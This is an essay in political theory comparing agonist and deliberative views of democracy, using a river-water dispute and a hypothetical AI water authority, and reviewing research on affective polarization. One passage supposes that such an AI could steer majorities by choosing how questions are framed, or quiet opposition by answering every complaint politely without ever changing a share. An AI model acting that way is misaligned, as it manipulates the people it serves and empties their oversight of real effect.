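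The case against AI rule can rest on weaker claims that evidence could overturn. To support premise 1, agonists can predict that some disagreements about ends will outlast fair and well-informed discussion. Dryzek and Niemeyer report on a citizens' jury that considered the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. Discussion changed the jurors' preferences a good deal, but they were still split. They disagreed partly about facts, however, such as whether a road that brings in tourists ultimately helps the forest. A fair test of premise 1 has to separate these disagreements from disagreements about ends.

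For premise 2, Knops suggests assuming that each actual consensus is hegemonic, but letting evidence disprove the assumption. An agonist who distrusts the river plan would then have to say who lost by it and how. If she looked hard and found nobody, she should accept that this particular plan excludes no one.

### Do deliberative democrats want consensus?

Deliberative democrats complain in turn that agonists attack a position hardly anyone holds. Curato, Dryzek and colleagues (2017), in *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, define consensus as agreement on both a course of action and the reasons for it, and say their field has rarely recommended it for real decisions. Discussion can end in a vote, a bargain, or a working agreement that people support for different reasons.

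This seems fair as a description of practice, but Mouffe's target is partly an ideal. In Joshua Cohen's classic formula, an outcome is legitimate only if it could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals. Habermas similarly ties the legitimacy of laws to whether all citizens could assent to them. Knops still thought in 2012 that deliberation would lose its rationale without the ideal of universal consensus. By these standards, even a law passed by 51 votes to 49 is legitimate only if everyone could have agreed to it. So Mouffe has real opponents, though they disagree with her more about how to judge decisions than about how meetings should end.

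Dryzek and Niemeyer replace the ideal of consensus with a weaker one, meta-consensus. It comes in three kinds: agreement on which values, which beliefs and which options count as legitimate. None of these requires agreement on which should prevail.

- *Normative* meta-consensus concerns values. The farmers accept that the region may properly care about the wetland, and the conservationists accept the same about the farms, though each group would put its own concern first.
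- *Epistemic* meta-consensus concerns beliefs. People accept that a disputed belief is reasonable to hold and relevant to the decision. A hydrologist and a farmer who has watched one spring for forty years may forecast different flows and still take each other's evidence seriously.
- *Preference* meta-consensus concerns the choice itself. People agree on which options are acceptable, or on how the options relate to each other, for instance as more or less of the same thing.

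The Colorado forum shows how much a limited meta-consensus can achieve. Between 60 and 70 people met monthly and then weekly with a mediator. The Christians included activists from anti-gay rights campaigns, one of which had won a 1992 ballot measure barring state and local governments from explicitly protecting gay people's civil rights. Although nobody was converted, the group eventually agreed that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views. It accepted moral education in schools, which the gay activists disliked, and sexually explicit material aimed at the gay community, which the Christians disliked. The mediator suggested that everyone go home when a discussion began afterwards about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice.

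This result is awkward for Mouffe as well as for Cohen. The participants did not agree on the reasons for their decision. Some of them also rejected equal legal protection for other participants, so they would probably fail Mouffe's test for an adversary, yet the group wrote a policy together. However, the forum only advised the state government, and people may find it easier to accept an opponent's measure when somebody else makes the final decision.

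Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that agonists already rely on normative meta-consensus, since calling some opponents adversaries and others enemies means admitting some values and excluding others. Mouffe would probably accept this, since in Electra she describes the conflictual consensus as the basis of pluralist democracy. So her agonism depends on a consensus about principles, and the consensus she denies is about what those principles require. Connolly relies on a looser meta-consensus, because he wants citizens to give up dogmatism and resentment towards people who differ from them.

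The remaining dispute is over how far the shared terms should stay open to challenge. Dryzek and Niemeyer think permanent challenge suits conflicts over identity, but call it a poor general principle for people who have decisions to make.

### A majority that goes in circles

Voting shows why decision-makers might want some agreement on the options. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether the farms (F), the city (C) or the wetland (W) gets first claim to the river's water in a drought. Its members rank the options as follows.

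| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | F | C | W |
| Councillor | C | W | F |
| Conservationist | W | F | C |

F beats C by two votes to one, C beats W by two to one, and W beats F by two to one. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to some other. The committee could vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If it starts with C and W, C wins and then loses to F. If it starts with F and C, F wins and then loses to W. The option held back until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting determines the result. The political scientist William Riker concluded from the possibility of such cycles that there is no will of the people for a vote to reveal, only the results of particular voting procedures.

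Suppose the conservationist preferred the farms to the city only because she thought irrigation water seeps back into the wetland while the city's water is lost. Her colleagues show her that the city returns most of its water after treatment and the farms return very little. Her ranking becomes W > C > F. C now beats both F and W by two to one, so it wins whatever the order of voting. An option that beats each of the others head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner. Every member still has the same first choice and the same view of what the river is for.

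The new rankings are *single-peaked* on the line F–C–W, meaning that each member has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The line might represent how much water the farms would have to give up. With three options, rankings are single-peaked exactly when nobody ranks the middle option last. The original rankings are not single-peaked on any line, because each option was somebody's last choice.

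The economist Duncan Black studied this pattern in the 1940s. If rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every rival. Any rival lies to one side of that favourite, so the middle voter and everybody whose favourite lies on the other side vote against it, and together they are a majority.

In 2002 the philosopher Christian List proposed measuring meta-level agreement by how close people's rankings come to being single-peaked along a dimension they consider important. There are good theoretical reasons to think discussion increases this kind of agreement, and Curato and colleagues say that empirical research has confirmed it, but do not say how large the effect is.

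Discussion does not always increase single-peakedness. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite an analysis by Iain McLean, List and colleagues of one such poll, on whether Australia should become a republic. Discussion left single-peakedness unchanged. McLean and colleagues thought this was because the issue was so prominent that people had a common view of the choice before they arrived.

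Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that politicians had supplied that common view. Monarchists, together with republicans who wanted a directly elected president, had attacked the proposed model as a "politician's republic". People ordered the options from most to least elitist before the poll and from republican to monarchist afterwards, and they agreed on the second ordering about as much as they had on the first.

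### Who draws the line

Agonists can reply that whoever defines the line holds power, as the river committee shows. If the members keep their first choices but come to see the issue as one of jobs per litre of water, the line becomes C–F–W, because the city supports the most jobs, the farms fewer and the wetland hardly any. If they rank the options to match, the councillor has C > F > W, the conservationist has W > F > C and the farmer still has F > C > W. F now beats both of the others. A line with the wetland in the middle would make W the winner. When each option has one supporter, the middle option always wins, so whoever persuades the committee what the dispute is about decides the result, even though the vote would look perfectly fair. This is very close to what Mouffe means by hegemony.

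Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that political elites can manufacture a meta-consensus out of popular symbols, and they object when an observer sets its boundaries instead of letting the participants discover them. But somebody still has to enforce those boundaries. Dryzek and Niemeyer would exclude any factual claim supported only by science that partisans fund or carry out. On climate change, they apply this rule to the fossil fuel industry and to the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group. They would still give a hearing to residents who report illness near a polluted site. These may be sensible judgments, but an agonist will ask who decides which scientists are partisans.

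The reply has limits, because a line has no effect unless voters reorder their preferences, and sometimes they have good reason to. The conservationist changed her ranking after learning where the city's water goes, which an engineer can check. But the jobs line selects one value and treats it as the subject of the dispute, and a member can reasonably ask why the committee is counting jobs and not birds. So agonists have a legitimate complaint about some ways of framing a choice, and disputes over money and water need protection from such framing as much as disputes over identity do. A modest form of Premise 2 survives, namely that even a fair majority vote may rest on somebody's power to say what the vote is about.

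### How much agreement a decision needs

To reach a decision, the committee must agree on which options to vote on and accept that the vote settles the matter for now, but it does not have to agree on what the river is for. If the members also see the options along a single scale, or narrow them to two, the chair can no longer pick the winner by choosing the order of voting. The losers may still think the result is wrong and campaign to reverse it.

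An AI water authority can reach a decision without any agreement among the people along the river, because its weighted scores cannot form a cycle. If one way of dividing the water scores higher than a second, and the second scores higher than a third, the first must score higher than the third. This consistency comes from using a single set of weights. A dictator's preferences would be consistent for the same reason, so the consistency is no evidence that the people agree about anything.

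To be legitimate, the authority would need at least the same agreement as the committee. That agreement would have to cover who sets the weights, which divisions the system may consider and how people can reopen the question. A divided region could agree on that much. So agonists cannot reject AI rule by arguing that it needs a consensus about ends that no society could reach.

Defenders of AI rule face their own difficulty if they appeal to majorities. Suppose the authority followed the majority by polling the region every month and always adopting the option that beat all the others. If it also wrote the questions, it could ask in June how much water the farms should give up and in July how many jobs each litre should support, and get a different majority without changing anyone's first choice.

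## Whether agonists romanticize conflict

If whoever frames a vote can decide its result, citizens have a reason to keep fighting over the framing. But fighting also does harm, and critics complain that agonists romanticize it. The complaint conflates the claims that conflict is unavoidable, that it is useful, and that there should be more of it. The first two can be true without the third, because whether more conflict is desirable depends on how much there already is.

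### What each agonist claims

Mouffe makes all three claims, though she makes the third only about particular times and places. She thinks conflict is unavoidable in every society. She also thinks it is useful. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict* she writes that it has an "integrative role", because when parties offer clearly different programmes, citizens can attach their passions to one of them, and through it to democracy. She wants more partisan conflict in Europe, and told the interviewer Pablo Ouziel that partisanship needs to be re-established there because the main parties have become too alike. But she wants less of the kind of conflict in which people see their opponents as evil, since they then want to eradicate them. For that reason, she warned in the same interview against calling right-wing populists fascists.

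August and Westphal (2024), in *Theorizing democratic conflicts beyond agonism*, trace Connolly's historical reasons for valuing contest to his picture of late modern life, in which people with different ultimate moral beliefs can no longer avoid each other and have no prospect of agreeing. He finds contest useful when it helps people see that their identities could have been different. He wants more of that questioning, but he thinks agonistic respect should reduce hostility.

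James Tully is more open to the charge of romanticizing dialogue than of romanticizing conflict. He starts from cultural diversity, especially in Canada. Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities demand recognition, and this leads to conflict because granting it would change things for other groups. Tully wants the parties to enter a dialogue in which each assumes it has something to learn from the other. He thinks this can create solidarity even while they continue to disagree. He doesn't ask for more conflict, and August and Westphal criticize him for neglecting protest and sabotage. They point out that the American civil rights movement needed civil disobedience to get racial inequality onto the agenda.

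### What a fight does to each side

The charge therefore fits Mouffe best, and the German social scientist Vincent August makes it against her in *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024). Because she never sets out a theory of conflict, he searched her main theoretical books for every use of the word and pieced one together. In his reconstruction, she holds that conflict is ineradicable, stirs emotion and builds group identities. From this she concludes that liberal democracy is valuable because it recognizes conflict as legitimate instead of suppressing it, and that a democracy lasts only if its institutions give citizens real alternatives to fight over.

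August agrees that conflict can be productive, but he objects that the emotion and group identity Mouffe values have other effects, which she hardly discusses.

1. Conflict with outsiders unites a group and makes its members more committed.
2. A group that needs unity to win becomes less tolerant of dissent, so doubters fall silent, leave or get thrown out.
3. Power concentrates in leaders who can act quickly and speak for everyone.
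4. The members who remain are more hostile to the other side, readier to believe the worst of it and readier to use harsh tactics.
5. The other side closes ranks in response, which gives the first group new reasons to do the same.

Suppose a few members of the farmers' union have deep wells and partly agree with the city. The union lets them say so in a quiet year, but during a campaign their neighbours call them traitors and they stop coming to meetings. The average farmer at meetings is now angrier, although no farmer has changed his mind. The union's committee starts calling blockades without a vote, and the city elects a mayor who promises to break them.

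Sociologists have known about this for a long time. Georg Simmel described in 1904 how conflict leads groups to tighten their discipline, and Lewis Coser developed the idea in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). August finds the omission surprising in Mouffe, who began as a critic of Marxism when other critics were condemning Marxist parties for dominating their own members. She now recommends a left populist movement, but says little about what would protect dissenters inside it. The spiral also suggests how White's fear could come true, since campaigning hard may be enough to make adversaries think in terms of friends and enemies.

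These are tendencies, and August admits that conflict theorists cannot yet say exactly when groups centralize or enforce uniformity. August and Westphal mention a grassroots group called the Planet Protection Society, whose members had strong solidarity but avoided outside conflict because they wanted to have fun, so solidarity evidently doesn't have to produce hostility. But the example is little help to Mouffe, because she wants groups that define themselves against an opponent. Measuring how strong the tendencies are among ordinary voters takes surveys and experiments on partisan hostility.

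August also asks where the trust between opponents comes from. Mouffe's account of how citizens become loyal to democracy does not explain how people who are fighting reach a conflictual consensus. Simmel's answer is that opposition is already a relationship, because groups that fight have to deal with each other. Coser adds that strangers learn about each other by fighting and often end up with rules that both accept. The farmers and the council might begin with blockades, learn which of each other's threats are serious, and settle into an annual hearing that both attend despite disliking it.

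Agonists could adopt this explanation without giving anything up. They may find it harder to welcome August's conclusion that conflict can integrate a society through exhaustion as well as emancipation. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that trials and elections seldom produce real agreement, but get people to accept an outcome by giving them roles to play and using up their energy.

August's search also found that Mouffe usually writes warmly of "struggle" and "confrontation" and coldly of "competition" and "dialogue", which is the closest his findings come to showing romanticism in the ordinary sense. She sometimes dismisses negotiation because it contains no real antagonism, yet elsewhere she describes liberal democratic politics as constant negotiation. Even a dull negotiation, such as one over irrigation rights, can shift as much power as a march. August thinks a democracy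 may need several kinds of conflict, such as strikes for some disputes and citizens' assemblies for others.

### How conflicts grow and end

August and Westphal argue that agonists mistake one phase of a conflict for the nature of conflict. To separate the phases, they first distinguish escalation that makes a conflict more intense from escalation that makes it more extensive. Either kind can affect the people involved, their aims or the pace of events. The dispute over the river might escalate as follows.

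| | More intense | More extensive |
|---|---|---|
| People | Farmers and townspeople grow more hostile | Neighbouring valleys take sides |
| Aims | The union stops asking for more water and demands a new council | The quarrel spreads to taxes and schools |
| Time | Each move brings a faster countermove | The dispute drags on for years |

Escalation can feed on itself, but it is limited because people get bored, run out of money or have to go to work. Democracies add to these limits by giving people other things to do and by providing courts, where disputes can occupy opponents for years. They also create ties that cut across disputes. A farmer who opposes a councillor over water may be her ally over a new hospital, so each has a reason not to ruin the other. Such ties may fail once a conflict has become very bitter.

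Reconciliation follows de-escalation, as former opponents find a way to live with what happened. August and Westphal describe a lethal attack on an abortion clinic in a Boston suburb. Years later, leaders from both sides of the abortion debate revealed that they had been holding talks, in which they had seen the trade-offs in their own positions and formed close relationships. Reconciliation can also be unplanned. West German student radicals of 1968 eventually needed jobs, and employers needed recruits, so people who had fought each other became colleagues.

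August and Westphal suggest that agonists could use reconciliation to explain the conflictual consensus. If so, opponents may become adversaries after a fight as well as before one, and Mouffe should care as much about how fights end as about whether parties offer a real choice. But reconciliation can also suppress a grievance. For example, the usual story of German reunification left out the sale of eastern businesses to western investors, and critics have since reopened the matter.

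The other agonists' advice suits some phases of a conflict better than others. The respect Connolly recommends works best while a dispute is still fairly mild, and his self-criticism is useful again once the dispute is over. Tully's dialogue suits wage disputes and civil disobedience better than conflicts in which the parties no longer want a fair negotiation. But August and Westphal think citizens sometimes need to escalate an issue, particularly when powerful people have deliberately depoliticized it.

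Their framework is a persuasive list of things that can happen, but it doesn't include how often they happen. They draw much of it from research on wars, violence and small groups, and they acknowledge that there is hardly any research on how conflicts inside democracies wind down.

### Who pays for contest

Conflict burdens some groups more than others. In *Agonism and pluralism*, Deveaux (1999) finds no basis for the claim that agonistic politics would include cultural minorities better than liberalism does. She mainly criticizes Connolly, Honig and two theorists of active citizenship, Hannah Arendt and Benjamin Barber. They assume that most citizens have, or could develop, political demands they want to press in public. But some religious and ethnic communities keep out of politics because they value privacy or put their faith first. Those who do want to take part need free time, education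 and practice in public argument, which richer groups have more of.

Connolly and Honig also expect public contest to loosen fixed identities by showing people how contingent those identities are. Deveaux thinks it could just as easily harden them, since people in opposing camps may struggle to notice what they have in common. She offers this only as a possibility, and neither side has data for its claim. August's account of how groups close ranks gives some reason to side with her, at least when a group feels threatened.

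Deveaux would rely more on law and on mediation, in which a third party gets opponents to listen to each other and make concessions without having to agree about values. But she quotes John Dryzek's warning that mediation can disguise the co-optation of the weak by the powerful. Minorities are not necessarily safer under deliberative democracy. Her later chapter *Deliberative Democracy and Multiculturalism* (2017) notes that critics accuse it, too, of including minorities on unjust terms. Any theory that expects a lot of participation will burden people who have little time or desire to participate.

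Conflict can do much more harm in deeply divided societies. In *Deliberative democracy in divided societies* (2005), Dryzek discusses groups whose claims about who they are contradict each other, sometimes with murderous results. He wants an alternative both to agonism and to consociational democracy, in which the leaders of rival groups share power. The article's subtitle includes the phrase "agonism and analgesia", where "analgesia" (pain relief) presumably refers to the deal between leaders. Dryzek would keep power-sharing but weaken the state's sovereignty, and have citizens deliberate in a public sphere that is partly detached from the state and crosses national borders. This distance from the state may let people argue more openly about who they are, because the argument will not decide who controls the police.

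Mouffe could answer that she wants to turn antagonism into agonism because unrestrained passion gets people killed. But agonism presupposes a conflictual consensus, which people in a deeply divided society often lack. She told Ouziel that liberals could not understand the break-up of Yugoslavia because they thought antagonism belonged to the past. That may be a fair criticism, but it does not show that her remedy would have worked. The Yugoslav republics held competitive elections in 1990, nationalist parties won several of them, and war began the following year.

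### Whether suppressed conflict returns

Mouffe's best reply is that avoiding conflict does more harm than having it openly. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, she argues that when parties offer no real choice, people's passions find no democratic outlet and attach instead to nation, religion or ethnicity, or to moral values that nobody will bargain over. Her usual example is right-wing populism, but she has also blamed terrorism on the lack of such outlets. If she is right, critics who object to open conflict have overlooked these harms.

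Mouffe supports the claim by comparing France with Germany. The Occupy protests of the early 2010s were almost insignificant in France, while Germany had several camps despite its stronger economy. She thinks this is because young French people who might have joined a camp could campaign for Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the radical left's candidate in the 2012 presidential election. But France later had Nuit Debout, a movement that occupied squares in 2016, and the *gilets jaunes* protests, which began in 2018. Mélenchon won a larger share of the vote in 2017 than in 2012, so having a popular candidate to campaign for did not prevent street protests for long.

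Jacob Aasland Ravndal's *Explaining right wing terrorism and violence* provides a more systematic test by comparing right-wing violence in 18 West European countries between 1990 and 2015. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. In northern Europe, extensive right-wing violence occurred where high immigration was combined with low support for anti-immigration parties and extensive public repression of the radical right. In southern Europe, it occurred where economic hardship was combined with a history of authoritarian rule and extensive left-wing militancy.

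The northern pattern fits Mouffe's claim. People with a grievance had neither a successful party nor much freedom to express their views, and some turned to violence. Ravndal also finds in his thesis that right-wing terrorism and militancy were more widespread in Sweden than in Denmark, Finland or Norway. Sweden's main anti-immigration party did not enter parliament until 2010, long after its counterparts in Denmark and Norway.

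This evidence is suggestive at best. The two combinations involve six conditions, each of which can be present or absent, so there are 64 possible combinations, far more than there are countries to compare. Violence might also cause repression, rather than repression causing violence. And the worst attack of the period took place in Norway, where a far-right terrorist murdered 77 people in 2011. Norway's anti-immigration party was one of the strongest in Europe, and the killer had once been a member.

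Trends over time are inconclusive. *Is right wing terrorism and violence on the rise* (2019), from C-REX, a research centre on extremism in Oslo, reports that deadly right-wing violence in Western Europe fell to a historic low in 2014 while support for anti-immigrant parties was growing. But openDemocracy's *In western Europe, right wing terrorism is on the rise* reports that right-wing violence and right-wing populist parties rose together. Both articles draw on Ravndal's dataset, so the answer seems to depend on which years and attacks one counts.

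The outlet in the northern pattern is an anti-immigration party, but Mouffe regards the success of such parties as the worse form in which suppressed conflict returns. If voting for them prevents attacks, then by her standards one bad outcome prevents another. Testing her claim properly would require defining beforehand what counts as an outlet and what counts as a worse form. Otherwise she could explain any failure, including Yugoslavia's, by saying that the outlet was not democratic.

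One such test would compare districts where a dissenting party narrowly won its first seat with districts where it narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in most other ways. Mouffe's claim predicts that the districts where the party missed would see more threats and attacks in the following years. August's spiral could lead to the opposite result, because a seat gives the party money and a platform to rally its side. There might also be no change in either group, since many conflicts die out when people lose interest. Suppressed conflict seems most likely to return when its cause continues, as it would for farmers who lose water every month.

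### What the charge means for AI rule

The case against AI rule depends very little on the views that critics call romantic. The truth of Premise 1, that reason cannot settle some conflicts about ends, does not depend on whether anyone enjoys those conflicts. Premise 3 requires rulers to keep settlements open to challenge, but a person can support the right to strike without hoping for strikes. Mouffe's conclusion about quality also holds despite August's objection, because people can value the freedom to oppose their rulers even if opposition makes their own movements narrower and angrier. Her conclusion about stability is much less secure, but the argument does not need it, since a town that loses its water unjustly has a complaint even if it never riots.

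The charge weakens the perfectionist version of premise 3, because contest may teach citizens to govern themselves but may also teach them to obey their leaders and keep quiet about their doubts. A perfectionist would have to show that the benefit outweighs the harm. The balance is probably different for an annual hearing than for a blockade.

Defenders of AI rule can also appeal to the harms of conflict. If hearings over the river divide families and drive moderates out of the union, an authority that announced the shares each month would avoid those harms. A religious community that avoids politics might well prefer such an authority, but it would still want somebody to be able to object if its needs were undercounted. A right to challenge the authority's decisions gives people that protection without requiring them to regularly attend hearings.

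Conflict also provides information. August and Westphal note that protests can serve as early warnings of problems that institutions have missed. The eel fishers downstream may not appear in the authority's model until they protest. An AI authority could ask for complaints, and might process them better than a human office would, but this would help only if complaints could change something.

If it cannot, the authority might still produce calm by wearing people out. A court does this through years of paperwork. An AI system could answer every complaint within seconds, politely and at any length, without ever changing a share, until most people stopped writing. Open conflict over the river would end, but nobody could tell whether its users accepted the shares or had given up. Elections also wear people out, but the losers know when they can try again.

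## What research on affective polarization shows

Critics who accuse agonists of romanticizing conflict argue that political contest makes people hate their opponents and that this hatred damages democracy. Political scientists have run many experiments on the second claim but far fewer on the first.

### Measuring hostility

Researchers usually measure affective polarization by asking people to rate parties or their supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), then subtracting each person's rating of the other side from the rating of their own. In an example from the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, someone who gives their own party 90 and the other party 10 has a polarization score of 80. Average ratings are less extreme. After the 2024 US presidential election, Democrats rated Democrats at 75.9 and Republicans rated them at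 30.3, according to the *Election 2024 Report*.

The same score can reflect different levels of hostility. A farmer who rates their own party 90 and the other party 40 scores 50, and so does a neighbour who rates their own 60 and the other 10, but the neighbour is much more hostile to the other side. For this reason, many experiments report only the rating of the other side.

Europe's multi-party systems complicate the measurement, as Wagner explains in *Affective polarization in Europe*, because researchers must decide whose dislike of whom to count. One of Wagner's own measures looks at how widely a person's ratings spread around their average, and gives larger parties more weight. If v is a party's share of the vote, r is the person's rating of it and m is the person's weighted average rating, the score is

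√(sum over all parties of v × (r − m)²)

Suppose three parties have 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote, and a voter rates them 80, 60 and 10. The weighted average is 60 and the score is about 26. If the parties' shares were 60%, 35% and 5%, the same ratings would give a score of about 17, because the party this voter hates would get less weight.

Issue polarization is the distance between the policy positions of opposing groups. If the farmers' party wants farms to get 70 units of river water and the city's party wants them to get 30, the parties are 40 units apart. They could agree on 50 and still detest each other, or stay 40 units apart and get on well. *Polarization and the democratic system* distinguishes issue and affective polarization from intransigence and from sorting, in which people's various loyalties line up with their party. Mouffe wants parties to be far apart on issues without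 treating each other as enemies, so evidence of hostility counts against her only if distance on the issues tends to produce it.

### Harms outside politics

In a well-known study of the social effects of hostility, the economists Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla combined smartphone locations with local election results to estimate which American families included both Democrats and Republicans. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that these families' Thanksgiving dinners in 2016, about two weeks after the presidential election, were 30 to 50 minutes shorter than other families' dinners. The estimate is rough because the researchers inferred people's politics from where they lived.

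Other researchers use games with real money. *Tribalism in America* reports experiments on 1,210 Americans in May 2019, including a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Players treated strangers from their own party better than those from the other party, and this bias had grown since Barack Obama's presidency. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu cite studies that link partisan hostility to poor mental health, discrimination at work and avoidance of relatives and romantic partners from the other side.

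Hostility can also politicize questions that had seemed neutral. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* found this in responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, using a measure of hostility that the pandemic could not have influenced. Hostility made little difference to beliefs about issues that were already partisan. In the river region, townspeople who hate the farmers' party might reject its figures for water lost from a leaking canal, even though an engineer could check them.

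That complicates premise 1 of the agonist case, because some disagreements that look like conflicts about ends may be factual disputes that hostility has made hard to settle. Agonists who want to show that a disagreement persists after fair discussion should first check how much the participants dislike each other.

### Whether hostility damages democracy

Surveys have linked hostility to weaker support for democratic norms. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues studied such norms, including support for checks and balances, in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (2021). But leaders who attack the courts may also stir up hatred of their opponents, so hostility and weak support for norms could occur together without one causing the other. To test whether hostility itself has an effect, researchers have to change it and see what else changes.

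Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) ran five experiments with 12,341 Americans for *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* Four of them used a trust game, in which one player receives money and can send some of it to a second player. The researchers triple whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was the second player and was led to believe that the first player belonged to the other party and had taken the participant's party into account. The researchers randomly assigned participants to play three rounds with either trusting partners, who sent a lot, or distrustful ones, who sent nothing.

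Participants whose partners trusted them became much warmer towards the other party, a change equivalent to undoing about three decades of growth in affective polarization. They also became more comfortable with having friends or neighbours from that party. But their support for democratic norms did not change, and they were no more willing to punish their own representative in Congress for votes they disagreed with, or to reward one for working with the other party. Support for democratic norms also stayed the same in the fifth experiment, which replaced the game with exercises that corrected participants' misperceptions about the other party and had them reflect on a friend who belonged to it.

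Broockman and colleagues think this is because people making real political choices have more relevant things to consider, such as the economy or a candidate's policies. However, their experiments measured effects immediately and were mainly successful at reducing hostility, not increasing it, so years of rising hostility might still do harm that a few minutes of goodwill cannot undo.

Voelkel, Chu and colleagues reached a similar result with other methods in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (2022). Across three studies with 8,385 participants, they asked some people to describe a friend from the other party, corrected other people's beliefs about its policies, and showed others still a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and the Republican senator John McCain. These treatments raised warmth towards the other side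 by roughly 2 to 4 points, but none of them reduced support for undemocratic candidates, for redrawing districts to suppress the other party's votes, or for political violence.

For the megastudy, researchers and campaigners submitted 252 ideas for treatments, and the organizers tested 25 of them on 32,059 Americans. On average, a treatment reduced hostility by 5 points on a 100-point scale. The most effective one, a video of British people who bond despite their political disagreements, reduced it by 10.5 points. Several treatments also improved attitudes to democracy, but usually not the ones that reduced hostility most. Telling people how few of their opponents support undemocratic actions reduced their own support for such actions by 5.8 points. Four treatments, including three that had reduced hostility, increased support for undemocratic practices.

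Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments, so they could check whether the treatments that reduced hostility more also reduced other attitudes more. A correlation of 1 between the two effects would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

| Attitude | Treatments that reduced it | Correlation with effect on hostility |
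|---|---|---|
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 of 25 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 of 25 | −0.02 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 6 of 25 | 0.56 |

Hostility therefore seems to affect how people vote more than what they approve of. A voter may think it wrong to ignore an election result, yet still support a candidate who would ignore one, because abandoning that candidate helps the hated party. But the megastudy's 25 treatments are too few to rule out a moderate link between hostility and support for undemocratic practices. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.25 among 25 cases is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.6.

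### Evidence from other countries

Hostility may do more political damage outside the United States. The University of Bergen describes a 2026 study of about 18,000 people in nine democracies. Researchers told a third of them that supporters of their favourite party and of the party they liked least have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. In six countries, this raised warmth towards the disliked group by about 3 to 10 points.

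Taking the nine countries together, people who did the exercise were less inclined to avoid or discriminate against their opponents. They also gave more support to universal suffrage and to the disliked party's right to stand in elections. Their attitudes to aggression did not change, nor did their willingness to excuse politicians who break the rules. The results varied a lot by country. Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden each showed some improvement in attitudes to democracy or compromise. In the United States, almost nothing changed apart from a small and uncertain rise in warmth. In Italy, warmth rose but several other attitudes got worse.

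Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarization is dangerous. He suggests that American hostility may have become too entrenched for a short exercise to reveal its effects. The exercise may also have changed attitudes without making people warmer towards their opponents. In Brazil it slightly reduced support for undemocratic norms, and in France it made people less inclined to avoid the other side, with no real change in warmth in either country.

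Critics have some evidence that hostility weakens support for opponents' rights in some countries, but little evidence that reducing it would protect American democracy. In *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?*, Druckman and his co-authors recommend looking at a wider range of causes of backsliding, among both politicians and citizens. They still think hostility has probably made democracy work less well, and they want reformers to address the causes of hostility rather than its symptoms.

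### Why the effects fade

Even treatments that reduce hostility rarely do so for long. Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025). The average treatment improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. About 75% of that gain disappeared within a week, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), and the researchers found that almost nothing was left after two weeks.

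The megastudy found somewhat more durable effects. Two weeks later, about a third of the reduction in hostility remained, but only 7% of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices. The follow-up focused on treatments that had worked especially well, so it probably overstates how well the effects last in general.

Holliday and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether more treatment would work better. One gave some of its 3,500 participants several treatments at once, and the other repeated treatments over time among more than 5,000 people. Neither method produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. Westwood argues that politicians win votes and media companies win viewers by provoking outrage, so people return from the experiment to the conditions that made them hostile. That would explain why repeated treatments achieved so little, but the study did not test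 it.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether changing what people see every day affects affective polarization. They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days of normal use, a browser extension rearranged some participants' feeds for a week. An AI language model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that contained at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

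Users ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group when the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and 2.5 degrees colder when it added more of them. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals at least three years of the national trend. The estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The final survey was the day after the experiment, so it could not show whether the effect lasted. The changes in anger and sadness that participants reported while scrolling were no longer detected in that survey.

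This experiment helps agonists in one way, because it reduced hostility without removing political disagreement. About two-thirds of the political posts in participants' feeds were never flagged. But agonists will object that the model counted opposition to cooperation between the parties as a mark of hostility. Mouffe would hardly accept this, since she blames such cooperation for depriving voters of a choice. The problem is limited, because a post needed three other marks of hostility before the model flagged it. Still, in an exploratory analysis, people whose feeds contained more posts against cooperation tended to become colder towards the other party.

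### Whether clear party programmes raise hostility

Mouffe's advice to parties would do harm if offering voters a clear choice made them hate each other. Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, tested something close to this in ten Western countries. They asked some respondents an open-ended question to bring policy disputes to mind, and concluded that such disputes cause affective polarization. This is evidence against any agonist who thinks people can fight hard over policy without harming their relationships. However, the experiment only reminded people of disputes for a few minutes, so it did not test what happens when parties change what they offer voters for a decade.

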